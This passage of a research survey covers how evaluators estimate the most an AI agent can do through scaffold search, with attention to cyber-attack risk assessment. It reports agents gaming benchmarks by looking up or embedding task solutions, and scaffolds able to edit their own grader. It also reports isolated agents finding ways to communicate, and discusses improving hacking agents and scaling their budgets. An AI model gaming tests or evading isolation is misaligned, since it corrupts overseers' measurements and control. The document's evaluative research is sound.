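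People can also disagree about what counts as overfitting. *HarnessNet* (2026) describes another search on ALFWorld, which raised Qwen3.5-9B from 16.5% to 69.7% on held-out games by adding rules specific to the simulator. It presents these rules as reusable because the scaffold stored no answers to particular games. Under the definition used by Ding and colleagues, many of them would probably count as overfitting. The disagreement is about the intended task, since knowing that the microwave heats food is a real skill for an agent working in this simulator but of little use elsewhere.

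*Bad Genius* (2026) proposes changing the benchmark instead of the scaffold. Researchers keep the tasks, answers and scoring rule fixed, change the protocol around them so that a known shortcut no longer works, and measure how much of the gain remains. This avoids having to cut one mechanism out of tangled code, but someone must already know about the shortcut. A scaffold that can edit its own grader needs a different remedy, which *Harmony Harness* (2026) argues has to come from outside the scaffold. That paper also reports another perfect search score from rules that could not transfer.

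### Attackers with a single target

A gain from overfitting is worthless to a developer who wants a generally better agent. But an attacker may need to succeed against only one target, and could tune a scaffold to it just as these searches tuned theirs to a benchmark. Lou and colleagues similarly produced a separate program for every game. An evaluator who discards every gain that fails to transfer could therefore underestimate the danger.

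Whether to discard a shortcut depends on whether an attacker would have an equivalent. The flawed option in LiveMath exists only because of how someone wrote the questions, so a score that relies on it doesn't measure danger. But an attacker could compile and use a table of where a company keeps its files, even though that table is as specific as ALFWorld's table of where to find tomatoes.

How much an attacker can practise also matters. The ALFWorld search could test each scaffold on 50 games, read the full logs and start again after every failure. An attacker could do the same with an installed copy of a widely used web server, but usually has no copy of a private network to practise on.

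Evaluators could imitate an attacker who has a copy of the target by letting the search practise on each target and then testing the scaffold on a fresh installation with different passwords and secret files. The scaffold would then have to exploit a real weakness in the software, because a memorised password would no longer work. Unfamiliar targets would still be the better test for an attacker who can't practise. In either test, if a stronger model tuned the scaffold, evaluators should also run the scaffold with a weak model, because an attacker who has the stronger model may not need the tested one.

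## Comparisons between searches and maps of the design space

An audit can show that a gain is real, but not how much better the scaffold could have been. To find that out, researchers have to compare the search with something else. Any of these results would reveal that a search stopped too low:

- Repeated runs of the same search end at clearly different scores.
- A different method, or a search that may edit more of the scaffold, does better with the same model.
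- Somebody already knows the best design, and the search misses it.

Comparing two searches can show that one fell short of the model's maximum, but not that either reached it. Suppose one search ends at 45% and another at 60% on the same held-out tasks. Sampling error aside, the weaker search ended at least 15 points below the maximum. If both end at 45%, they may have reached the maximum, or both may have missed the same better design. A gap doesn't prove that the weaker search was in a local optimum, since it may have run out of rounds before finding a small improvement nearby. This distinction hardly matters to an evaluator, because the score is too low in either case.

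### Neural architecture search

Researchers know the best design only in small search spaces. The standard example comes from neural architecture search, which looks for good ways to connect the parts of a neural network. For *NAS-Bench-101* (2019), Ying, Klein and colleagues trained every network in one such space. Each network repeats a small block that has at most seven nodes and nine connections, with three operations to choose from (*FreeREA*, 2022), which allows about 423,000 different networks. According to *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025), the researchers trained each network to classify small images three times at each of four training lengths, for a total of more than five million runs.

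Anyone can use this table to test a search algorithm in seconds by looking up scores, and see how far its result falls short of the best entry. The best entry is the highest of some 423,000 noisy scores, so the optimizer's curse applies to it too. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) provided a similar table for a space of 15,625 designs and compared ten search algorithms on it.

In larger spaces nobody knows the optimum, so researchers can only compare methods with each other. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, found that many of these comparisons had been unfair. In two leading papers, the random search used for comparison had tried one network and eight networks respectively. Li and Talwalkar gave random search the same two days of processor time as DARTS, a leading method, and stopped training weak candidates early so it could try more than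 300 networks. The scores below are perplexities on a language-modelling benchmark, where lower is better.

| Method | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| Random search, 8 networks | 59.4 |
| Random search, over 300 networks | 56.4 |
| DARTS, published result and rerun | 55.7 and 55.9 |
| Random search with shared weights, two runs | 55.5 and 56.5 |
| Best hand-built network | 54.4 |

The version with shared weights saves time by training one set of weights for all candidates. Its two runs differed only in their random seeds, but one did better than DARTS and the other did worse, so one run of each method would not be enough to rank them.

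The better searches all ended within about a point of each other, partly because they shared a search space that lacked a more flexible output layer. The hand-built network used that layer and beat them, so their similar scores did not mark a ceiling. Li and Talwalkar expect that the networks found by search would also improve with that layer.

The analogy between network architectures and scaffolds has limits. Researchers can list every small network built from three operations, but not every Python program. A random network from a well-chosen space usually learns something, while random code crashes, so "random search" over scaffolds means sampling independent proposals from a language model with a lot of prior knowledge about agents. Training also adapts a network's weights to its architecture, which can make up for a mediocre design. A scaffold has to work with fixed weights, so nothing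 makes up for the lack of a tool the model needs. The gaps between good and bad designs are therefore probably larger for scaffolds, and missing a good design may matter more.

### A map of 28,568 workflows

Cadet, Cheng and colleagues came closest to producing such a table for agents in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, where they kept the workflows that a search normally throws away. They ran AFlow on logic, number and grid puzzles that a program can check exactly. GPT-5.4 proposed the workflows, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano ran them. AFlow could combine six building blocks, including a chain of prompts, a debate, and a group of workers that take turns adding to a shared document. Each workflow could make up to 20 model calls and had no tools.

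For every combination of puzzle type, difficulty and models, the researchers ran five searches of 20 rounds each and scored all the workflows on the same 20 puzzles. Of these searches, 1,701 finished. After dropping broken workflows and four puzzle types that no workflow solved, they had 28,568 workflows from 1,465 searches, covering 26 puzzle types.

An AI agent then looked for features of a workflow's code and prompts that predicted its score. The researchers tested the promising features on searches they had set aside, but only for the 13 puzzle types where such features could predict scores at all.

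| Feature of the workflow | Median difference in score | Puzzle types with a clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| Workers write to a shared document | +13.5 points | 6 of 10 |
| Longer prompts than the median | +11.8 points | 6 of 13 |
| More slots in the prompts for passing on information | +5.9 points | 7 of 13 |
| Begins with isolated workers whose answers one model combines | −4.5 points | 4 of 12 |

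These are correlations, and some may have ordinary explanations. Workflows with a shared document cost about twice as much to run as those with a debate or isolated workers, so extra compute may account for part of their lead. Prompt length could also be a proxy for the search round. Later rounds build on high-scoring parents, and if prompts also grow from round to round, long prompts will go with high scores even if length has no effect. Cadet and colleagues hid the round numbers from the analysing agent, but that doesn't remove this confound.

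How often AFlow used each building block is more informative about local optima. Isolated workers appeared in 45% of the workflows, and those workflows scored 16% on average, while the 21% that used a shared document averaged 23%. The most common combination, isolated workers followed by a chain of prompts, averaged 14%. The comparison is rough because the averages mix easy and hard puzzles, but the meta-agent seems to have kept returning to familiar designs when better ones were available.

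AFlow's rule for choosing parent workflows may have made this worse, because it barely favours good ones if the program uses the same 0-to-1 scale as the study's reported scores.

The study did five runs per condition but doesn't report the best score of each run, which would have shown directly how much repeated searches vary. The closest evidence is the log of a single search on a navigation puzzle. The search's score peaked at 90% in round 16, while the best workflow for that puzzle type reached 100%. The difference is two puzzles out of 20, and the higher score may come from an easier level or a stronger model.

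Minesweeper shows more clearly how rare a good workflow can be. All three GPT-5.4 models scored zero when asked directly, and so did at least three-quarters of the 1,079 workflows. The best workflow solved 60%. The published mean and standard deviation imply that at most four workflows scored that high, so at least 50 searches found nothing comparable. Many of those searches may have had no such workflow to find, since they included harder boards and the smaller model. Still, an evaluator who had run only one or two searches would probably have reported a score near zero.

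The discarded puzzles are a stronger reason for caution about agreement between searches. On four kinds of sliding-tile puzzle, all 4,421 workflows from more than 230 searches scored zero. Zero may be the maximum for workflows without tools. But the smallest version has only 181,440 solvable positions, so if GPT-5.4-mini could run Python, it could almost certainly write a short program that solves it.

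The map therefore describes a restricted class of scaffolds, one family of models, and only the parts of the design space that AFlow visited, so it omits any design that GPT-5.4 never proposed.

### Writing a workflow without a search

If searches keep finding the same few designs, a model might be able to write a good workflow straight away. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Search When You Can Transfer?*, tested this with a system called SWIFT, which works in two stages:

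1. Read the records of earlier AFlow searches on other benchmarks. Compare the best workflow from each with one that did poorly and one that failed completely, and write down design rules and rules for formatting answers.
2. Give a model these rules, the best earlier workflows, the list of AFlow's operators and a short description of the new task. The model writes the complete workflow in one reply.

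SWIFT writes a workflow for a benchmark without being given any workflow or search record from that benchmark. Writing one costs less than a cent, compared with $22.50 for an AFlow search on MATH.

Across five benchmarks, SWIFT averaged 85.3% and AFlow 82.3%, both using GPT-4o-mini to solve the problems. However, Du and colleagues took AFlow's scores from another paper instead of running it themselves. On the four benchmarks that appear in both sets of results, those scores are lower than the ones AFlow's developers had reported with the same model.

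| Benchmark | AFlow, as quoted by Du and colleagues | AFlow, original tests | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 93.5 | 94.3 |
| MATH | 51.3 | 56.2 | 55.1 |
| HumanEval | 90.9 | 94.7 | 95.4 |
| MBPP | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.3 |
| Average | 78.8 | 82.0 | 82.0 |

SWIFT's lead disappears against AFlow's original figures. SWIFT builds its workflows from AFlow's own operators, so the search behind the weaker AFlow results could have expressed designs that scored about three points higher, but it didn't find them. The original tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the meta-agent, which may explain why they did better. An evaluator who had only the weaker results would have underestimated GPT-4o-mini's maximum on MATH by about five points.

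Du and colleagues go further and argue that search is largely redundant, and even harmful, because it overfits to small sets of problems (only 33 for HumanEval). Overfitting is plausible, but their comparison can't separate its effect from that of weak proposals. SWIFT also depends on example workflows found by earlier searches. Without them, its score on MATH fell from 55.1% to 2.5%, below the 46.3% that GPT-4o-mini gets from a single call. By their own accounting, if the cost of those earlier searches is included, SWIFT becomes cheaper than AFlow only after about five new tasks.

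Their main evidence for redundancy is that the best workflows look alike. The typical workflow for mathematics produces several solutions, takes a vote and extracts the answer, while the typical one for programming writes code, runs tests and repairs failures. SWIFT kept over 93% of its average score when the researchers replaced the operators' names in the examples with random strings, so it seems to copy the arrangement of steps rather than the names.

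This convergence could reflect good designs or only shared habits, and we can't use SWIFT to find out which, because it passes the habits on. For example, it failed on a puzzle that gives the prices of an orange, a pineapple and a grape as 18, 27 and 15, and asks for the price of a mango. Each price is three times the number of letters in the name, so the answer is 15. SWIFT's workflow, modelled on examples from mathematics benchmarks, included an instruction to look for calculations, and the model answered 20.

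SWIFT's results also show an apparent limit on a model's performance that came largely from the test setup. On BigCodeBench, a set of harder programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini scored 31.6% by itself and 34.3% with SWIFT. Missing Python packages on the test machine caused 71% of the failures, and one package alone accounted for 290 of them. A better arrangement of model calls could not have fixed these failures, but permission to install packages might have.

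### Text, components and full code

A larger search space can contain better scaffolds, but it also contains many more bad ones. *AgentSwift* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends AFlow's space with modules for memory, tools and planning, and reports an average gain of 8.34% over earlier methods on seven benchmarks. It also starts from well-designed agents and trains a model to predict which candidates are worth testing, so the gain may not come from the wider space.

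Jiang and colleagues compared searches that differed in how much of the scaffold they could edit. Every search had ten rounds, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both designed the agents and did the tasks. The benchmarks covered customer service, household chores, crafting, online shopping and science experiments. The researchers ran each complete search three times on the household chores, which come from ALFWorld.

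| Search | What it may edit | Average on five benchmarks | ALFWorld, mean and standard deviation of three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt | written instructions | 20.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | listed components | 53.9 | 81.1 ± 2.4 |
| Meta-Harness | all code | 40.0 | 54.7 ± 19.2 |
| Hyperagents | all code, including the meta-agent | 62.6 | 71.6 ± 3.3 |
| ADIAS | all code | 78.4 | 93.3 ± 1.3 |

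Editing only text was clearly too restrictive. SkillOpt couldn't add a memory, which an agent needs to keep track of a long chore, and it scored zero in all three searches. Freedom to change more than text helped unevenly. The search over listed components beat one of the two earlier full-code searches on average and lost to the other, but it beat both on ALFWorld. A simple hand-built agent averaged 52.2, ahead of Meta-Harness.

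Jiang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Editing the full code allows better agents, but good ones are so rare among all possible edits that a short search may not find them. The table is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the methods differ in much more than what they may edit. Ten rounds is also short for Meta-Harness, whose typical run tests about 60 scaffolds. Nobody has yet tested one method with several sizes of search space and several search budgets, which would show when the extra freedom starts to produce better agents.

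The ALFWorld column shows that a search can reliably reach the same score on repeated runs without reaching the model's limit. Meta-Harness's scores varied so much between runs that anyone would doubt a single result. The three runs of Agentic Harness Engineering, however, all scored around 81%, and an evaluator might have taken that for the model's limit, but ADIAS reached 93% with the same model.

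ADIAS gets better results mainly by keeping better records. It maintains a list of recurring failures and notes the evidence for each, the repairs already tried and whether the failure has come back. In each round it picks a few failures to work on, chooses the earlier agent that is the best starting point for repairing them, and changes at most three components. Jiang and colleagues altered one part of ADIAS at a time on three of the benchmarks, keeping the design space and the number of rounds the same.

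| Version | Average on three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Full ADIAS | 88.8 |
| Always starts from the best-scoring agent | 73.8 |
| No search for public information about the task | 72.9 |
| Always starts from the latest agent | 54.5 |
| Raw archive instead of a list of failures | 52.7 |

This is cleaner evidence than the comparison between methods. A search over the same code, with the same model, could end 36 points lower because of how it kept its records. Token use doesn't explain the gap either. On the customer-service tasks, the version with the raw archive used 7.7 million tokens to design agents and scored 65.6%, while the full system used 8.1 million and scored 81.3%.

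The logs show how the searches got stuck. In the crafting game, the agent's command "get quartz" was rejected because it needed a number, as in "get 1 quartz". The version with the raw archive kept returning to its two best early agents and trying new prompts, but it never identified the missing number. It finished at 32%, while the full system reached 91%. On ALFWorld, the version that always started from the best-scoring agent judged agents by their current score instead of their potential, so it returned repeatedly to its third agent from round 4 to round 10. It tried a different repair each time but didn't combine the partial successes.

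ADIAS had an advantage over the searches it beat because, before the first round, it looks up public information about the task, including common mistakes and useful strategies but not the answers. Without this step, its average score fell by 16 points. An attacker could look up the same information, so the higher score is a fair estimate of what the model can do. However, part of ADIAS's lead comes from better information rather than a better search.

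The researchers repeated the comparison on 32 customer-service tasks with three more models. ADIAS came first with all four, but the ranking of the other searches depended on the model. Meta-Harness scored below both Agentic Harness Engineering and Hyperagents with DeepSeek-V4-Flash (43.8%), but above both with GLM-5.2 (78.1%). An evaluator who chose one of these three in advance could easily have chosen the wrong one for the model under test.

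An evaluator can also combine the results of several searches instead of only picking the best agent. The three agents that Meta-Harness produced for ALFWorld averaged 54.7%, but 89.6% of the games were completed by at least one of them. Some of the gain comes from having three attempts at each game. However, if an attacker can tell when an attempt has succeeded, the combined figure is the better lower bound on what the model can be made to do, even though an evaluator might have dismissed the individual searches as failures.

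## Records of rival and later scaffolds on the same models

Unlike researchers' own comparisons of two searches, a public leaderboard includes teams the researchers didn't choose, with their own ideas and often a commercial reason to do well. If one of these teams gets a higher score from the same frozen model within the same budget, the best score found earlier was not an upper bound, however thorough the search was. These natural experiments require almost nothing of an evaluator, but nobody controlled the conditions.

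### Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2

Lee and colleagues developed Meta-Harness, which uses full execution logs to guide its search for scaffolds. They compared the scaffolds it found with the leaderboard's entries for the same two models. The table shows some of the results, with a blank where they list no score.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ForgeCode | 81.8% | |
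| Meta-Harness | 76.4% | 37.6% |
| Capy | 75.3% | |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% | 33.7% |
| Goose | | 35.5% |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 28.3% |
| mini-SWE-agent | | 29.8% |
| Claude Code | 58.0% | 27.5% |
| OpenHands | | 13.9% |

The search's estimate for Opus 4.6 seems to be at least five points too low. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce ForgeCode's score from its public code, and they suspect that it depends on unpublished parts. This alone is a weak objection to the score, because a scaffold with unpublished parts can still bring out a real ability.

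The Terminal-Bench team found a more serious problem. In several trials, ForgeCode had downloaded the task's solution from the internet and put it in the file of notes it writes for itself at the start of each task. The team changed the scores for those trials to zero. Codesota's *Terminal-Bench*, a copy of the leaderboard from 27 April 2026, lists ForgeCode with Opus 4.6 at 79.8%. The rescoring probably explains why this is lower than the earlier score.

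ForgeCode's remaining lead over Meta-Harness is 3.4 points, or three tasks, which is about the size of the sampling error. Both teams also improved their scaffolds on the tasks used for the final score. ForgeCode's developers say their fixes carried over to other models and did not overfit, but their scaffold's 78.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro came from the same tasks. Lee and colleagues checked their scaffolds for text copied from particular tasks, which would not catch an agent that looked up a solution during a run. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence against the search than it seemed with ForgeCode's original score of 81.8%.

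With Haiku 4.5, Meta-Harness scored highest and OpenHands, an established open-source agent, scored lowest. An evaluator who had tested Haiku only in OpenHands would have reported little more than a third of the best score. The 100-line mini-SWE-agent scored more than twice as much as OpenHands, so the OpenHands setup may have been faulty. Kapoor and colleagues warn that scaffolds can fail silently and make a model look weaker than it is.

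### Gains over time

In February 2026, Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% in Terminus 2, a plain scaffold from the benchmark's own team. ForgeCode's entry scored 17 points higher a month later, but Terminus-KIRA had already reached 74.7% in February, so most of the gap comes from the choice of scaffold rather than the later date. The gap between the best February entry and the best March entry is a better measure of progress. The figures below come from Codesota.

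| Model | Best in February 2026 | Best in March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% (Terminus-KIRA) | 79.8% (ForgeCode) | +5.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.8% (Terminus-KIRA) | 80.2% (TongAgents) | +5.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 77.3% (Droid) | 78.4% (SageAgent) | +1.1 |

The first two gains are larger than the leaderboard's error margins. Unless they come from undetected look-ups, an estimate made with the best public scaffold in February would have been about five points too low within weeks.

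For two older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, no entry in the top 30 had beaten the records from December and January. This is poor evidence that the models had reached their ceiling, because teams tend to switch to new models when they come out. The data company Snorkel AI published a list for the revised benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, with entries from as late as September 2026, but its top ten includes only two scaffolds for GPT-5.5, both from April.

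The gap is larger for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which the model solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search had reached 50.0% with a model of the same name. The two tests used different sets of tasks, and may also have used different model versions and amounts of compute. Even so, the 12-point gap makes it hard to treat 50.0% as the model's limit.

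METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in the study and put less work into the others. METR treats the published results as reasonable lower bounds.

### Unequal budgets

A rival scaffold's higher score shows that an earlier search fell short only if both had the same budget. In September 2025, the Terminal-Bench (2025) team announced that OB-1, then the top-scoring agent, had run without the required time limits. Its developers resubmitted it with the correct limits and came first again. The team later removed OB-1 because its program contained encrypted solutions to the tasks.

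Time limits can greatly affect scores even when everyone follows the rules. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found that switching the same OpenAI model from the Codex scaffold to Terminus 2 lowered its accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by as much as 29.9 points. The gap closed when they raised the time limit for each task, so they conclude that it came from a lack of time rather than a lack of ability.

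An evaluator should interpret this according to how much time the attacker has. If an attacker has only an hour before defenders respond, the faster scaffold is a real danger, and a test with the slower one would badly understate it. If the attacker has a week, a longer run with the slower scaffold would have given much the same estimate without a search for a better design. The Terminal-Bench team now treats any change in the agents' computing resources as a reason to rerun all the trials.

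Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice while keeping its name, and that resellers may serve compressed versions. A later team's gain could therefore come from a different model rather than a better scaffold.

### Leaked answers and selective reporting

Terminal-Bench's tasks are public and its agents can use the internet, so an agent can find a solution online even if its designers didn't intend it to. On other benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found agents looking up the correct answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination. Its staff confirmed the cases they report by reading the transcripts, but warn that they may have missed others. Leaks can also come from an agent's developers. The Terminal-Bench team removed an entry called Pilot because its developers had uploaded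 each task's tests with the agent. The developers said this was an accident.

Scores that rely on such look-ups overstate the danger, because an attacker would find no published solution for a new target.

Companies also choose which results to publish. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) collects scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists two more for GPT-5.5.

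| Source and scaffold | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published comparison | 88.0% | 78.9% |
| Anthropic, mini-SWE-agent | about 81% | 82.7% |
| Official leaderboard, developer's own scaffold | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Official leaderboard, Terminus 2 | 78.2% | 74.6% |

Each company reports a higher score for its own model than its rival reports for that same model. Either score might be an honest lower bound on what the model can do, but an evaluator who relied on the rival's score would have an estimate four to seven points lower.

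A team that tries to beat a record and falls short has little reason to submit its result, so the leaderboard doesn't show how many attempts went into each improvement. Vals AI, a testing company, avoids some of this problem by running every model in the same scaffold, Terminus 2. This makes the models easier to compare, but with Opus 4.6, Terminus 2 scored 17 points below the best scaffold on the leaderboard.

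### Minimal scaffolds and stronger models

If better models need less help, the choice of scaffold might soon stop mattering, and a test with a simple scaffold would come close to the maximum. Some results support this. Barbaste and colleagues cite a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified for mini-SWE-agent. In later results from the benchmark's "Bash only" ranking, where agents have just a command line, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of the tasks and Gemini 3 Flash 75.8%, as reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.8 in mini-SWE-agent is almost four points higher than the leaderboard's figure for the same model in Claude Code, a far larger program.

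These results show that a small scaffold can match a large commercial one, but not that it comes close to the best possible scaffold. Mini-SWE-agent also beat Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, but three other scaffolds then beat mini-SWE-agent by 4 to 8 points.

The gaps between scaffolds look smaller on the newer leaderboard. Six models appear there in two scaffolds each, and each model's two scores differ by 0.4 to 8.1 points, while Opus 4.6's scores ranged over more than 20 points on Terminal-Bench 2. But two scaffolds will usually span a narrower range than ten. The tasks have also become easy for current models. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a harder set of 74 tasks, Claude Fable 5 scores 33.8% in Claude Code, compared with 83.1% on version 2.1. The published results for the harder set pair each model with only one scaffold, so they can't show whether the gaps have widened again.

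Starace tested the idea directly in June 2026 on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants, such as searching the web and reading files. The experiment ran five models in three scaffolds:

- a basic loop that alternates between reasoning and acting;
- a scaffold with separate roles for planning, acting and rating the work;
- a scaffold that writes a full plan first and then carries it out.

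Before collecting data, Starace predicted that the scaffold would matter less for more capable models. The table shows the difference between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds, in percentage points.

| Model | Level 1 (easier) | Level 2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
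| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Among the Claude models, the prediction held only on the easier tasks. Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the basic loop and 84% in the three-role scaffold. GPT-5.5 scored about the same in every scaffold, so the pattern may depend more on model family than on ability.

The 28-point figure leaves out attempts that crashed because of a fault in Anthropic's web tool, which mostly affected the two more structured scaffolds. If those attempts count as failures, the gap for Opus falls to 14 points. The basic loop also had a different web tool and no text editor, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of splitting up the roles. This difference in tools matters less to an evaluator, because tools are part of the scaffold and a poor set also lowers the measured score.

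### Simpler agents for penetration testing

Happe and Cito (2026), in *Cochise*, report that in their own research on automated break-ins, simpler scaffolds with more capable models gradually replaced complex early ones. Their current agent has 630 lines of code, while three other penetration-testing agents have 3 to 15 times as much core code. They tested it on a practice network of Windows servers divided into three domains, starting from one machine already inside the network. The agent took over all three domains in three out of five runs with Gemini 3 Flash and in three out of five with Claude Opus 4.7.

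Some structure still seemed to help. Cochise has a planner that keeps track of the whole attack and hands each task to a fresh agent. In Happe and Cito's test on the same network, mini-SWE-agent managed a first break-in but did not go on to a multi-stage attack. They caution that the test was a pilot with one model at one point in time, and they expect the necessary scaffolding to keep shrinking.

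Happe and Cito did not run the older, more complex agents with the new models. Their study therefore shows that a small scaffold is now enough to take over a badly maintained network, which matters to a safety evaluator, but it does not rule out that a better scaffold would do more. They also say that this network leaves little room to measure further progress.

### The proposed plateau

Barbaste and colleagues suggest that, for a fixed model and set of tasks, success rises with the complexity of the scaffold and then levels off. Without a loop or any tools, the agent can't work. A few additions, such as a command line and a file of background information, then raise its success rate steeply. After that, more code mainly makes the agent safer and more convenient. They call this a "guiding intuition" that still needs testing, since they read source code and ran no agents.

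Agentic Harness Engineering, cited alongside mini-SWE-agent, produced a scaffold that hardly improved on its command-line seed on SWE-bench Verified. This result fits a plateau, but the same scaffold gained several points over the seed on Terminal-Bench 2, so a seed can be on a plateau for one set of tasks and not for another.

Even a well-measured plateau would describe only the scaffolds that people had built. Let *m*(*c*) be the highest true success rate of any scaffold with complexity *c* or less. *m*(*c*) can't fall as *c* grows, because a higher limit still includes every simpler scaffold. The scaffolds that teams have tried can score no higher than *m*(*c*) but may score far lower, so their scores could stay flat while *m*(*c*) keeps rising.

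A plateau could still support a forecast. Suppose *n* teams have published scaffolds for a model and *m* more teams try, and the newcomers are neither better nor worse than the earlier teams. Each of the *n* + *m* entries is then equally likely to be the best, so ignoring ties,

chance that a newcomer sets a new record = *m* / (*n* + *m*).

After ten entries, one more team has a 9% chance of beating the record, but the chance that at least one of a hundred more teams does so is 91%. A short run without a new record means little, because five new teams would all fail to beat the best of twenty earlier ones 80% of the time anyway. Hundreds of failures by skilled teams would be better evidence that likely attackers won't do much better than the testers. But these probabilities don't show how large the next improvement will be, and they understate the chance of one if newcomers have new tools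 or can learn from the earlier scaffolds.

Scores can also level off because of faults in the test rather than limits in the model. When the Terminal-Bench (2026) team repaired the benchmark for version 2.1, it found nine tasks that had broken because outside software had changed, and eight that gave agents too few resources for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests, such as one that asked for a database query in one dialect and checked for another. The repairs raised the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 by about 12 points, with no change to the model or the scaffold. Several tasks that no agent had solved before became solvable, and each of the 89 has now been solved by at least one agent.

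In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation worked out how to exchange messages and files. METR (2026) found that they reached milestones they could not have reached alone. Nobody had designed this configuration, so a plateau in the scores of human-built scaffolds would not have been evidence of it.

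## Scaffold search in assessments of dangerous capabilities

Most published scaffold searches have improved agents at harmless tasks such as repairing software. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) uses such a search in a cyber risk assessment. Assessors usually test a hacking agent as its developer built it, but an attacker can keep improving it. The researchers therefore measured how much an attacker with a small budget could improve an agent without outside expertise or a stronger model.

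### Five ways to improve a hacking agent

The agent used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. It ran in a scaffold that other researchers had built for capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find text hidden in a practice system. The main set of exercises came from a competition for high-school students. Wei and colleagues dropped ten broken exercises and split the rest into 54 for development and 36 for testing.

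They tried five ways of improving the agent:

1. Make repeated attempts at the same exercise.
2. Allow more steps in each attempt.
3. After a failed attempt, have the model read the record and add advice to the prompt for the next one.
4. Fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts at the development exercises.
5. Search for a better workflow on the development exercises, using the procedure from Meta Agent Search with the same model as the meta-agent.

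Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it doesn't count toward the most a fixed model can be made to do. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can still fine-tune the model, and training on 33 successful attempts was enough to improve the agent's results on the test exercises.

The value of each method depends on whether the attacker can start again after a failure. An attacker studying a copied file can retry, so all five methods are available. On a live system, a failed attempt can lock an account or alert the defenders, so the attacker may get only one try and has to improve the agent beforehand, mainly by fine-tuning it or searching for a better workflow.

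### Gains for under $36

Wei and colleagues compared the methods at a budget of eight GPU-hours, which cost less than $36. The unchanged agent solved 58% of the test exercises in a single attempt. Prompt refinement did best, raising success by more than 40% relative to that baseline, to at least 81%. It beat repeated plain attempts even though the budget allowed 33 of those at the usual length and only up to 15 rounds of refinement.

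The 40% gain comes from comparing one attempt with as many as 15 and counting an exercise as solved if any attempt succeeded. Much of the gain is therefore due to having more tries. It fairly measures the danger from an attacker who can start again, but overstates what someone with one try could achieve. The test set is also small, so each exercise changes the score by almost 3 points.

The workflow search also found better workflows, but their scores fluctuated widely from round to round. Wei and colleagues attribute this to weak feedback, since the meta-agent saw only success rates. The later experiments with full execution logs support this explanation. The eight-hour budget also allowed three rounds at most, because each took about two GPU-hours, mostly for testing. The original runs of Meta Agent Search had 25 or 30 rounds.

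Thirty rounds of search would have taken about 63 GPU-hours, or less than $300 at the same price. An attacker who then used the resulting scaffold against a thousand targets would have paid under 30 cents per target for the search. The comparison shows that prompt refinement is the better use of $36, but it is little evidence of what an attacker with a few hundred dollars should do.

### Larger budgets for cyber tests

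The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested much larger token budgets while keeping the scaffold simple. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, describes runs of up to 50 million tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so an attacker could easily afford one.

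Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. To show how this could affect a risk assessment, AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. On those figures, each doubling of the budget adds about 5.4 percentage points. Evaluators who tested such a model with a tenth of an attacker's budget would underestimate its success rate by about 18 points, even if the attacker had no better scaffold.

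In other AISI tests, seven models attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and a shorter one on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no special technical skill from the operator. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the 32-step attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

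The effect is also large when AISI measures time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million. AISI acknowledges that its standard limit of 2.5 million tokens and its plain scaffold understate what models can do. It keeps the limit for some tests because without it models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon.

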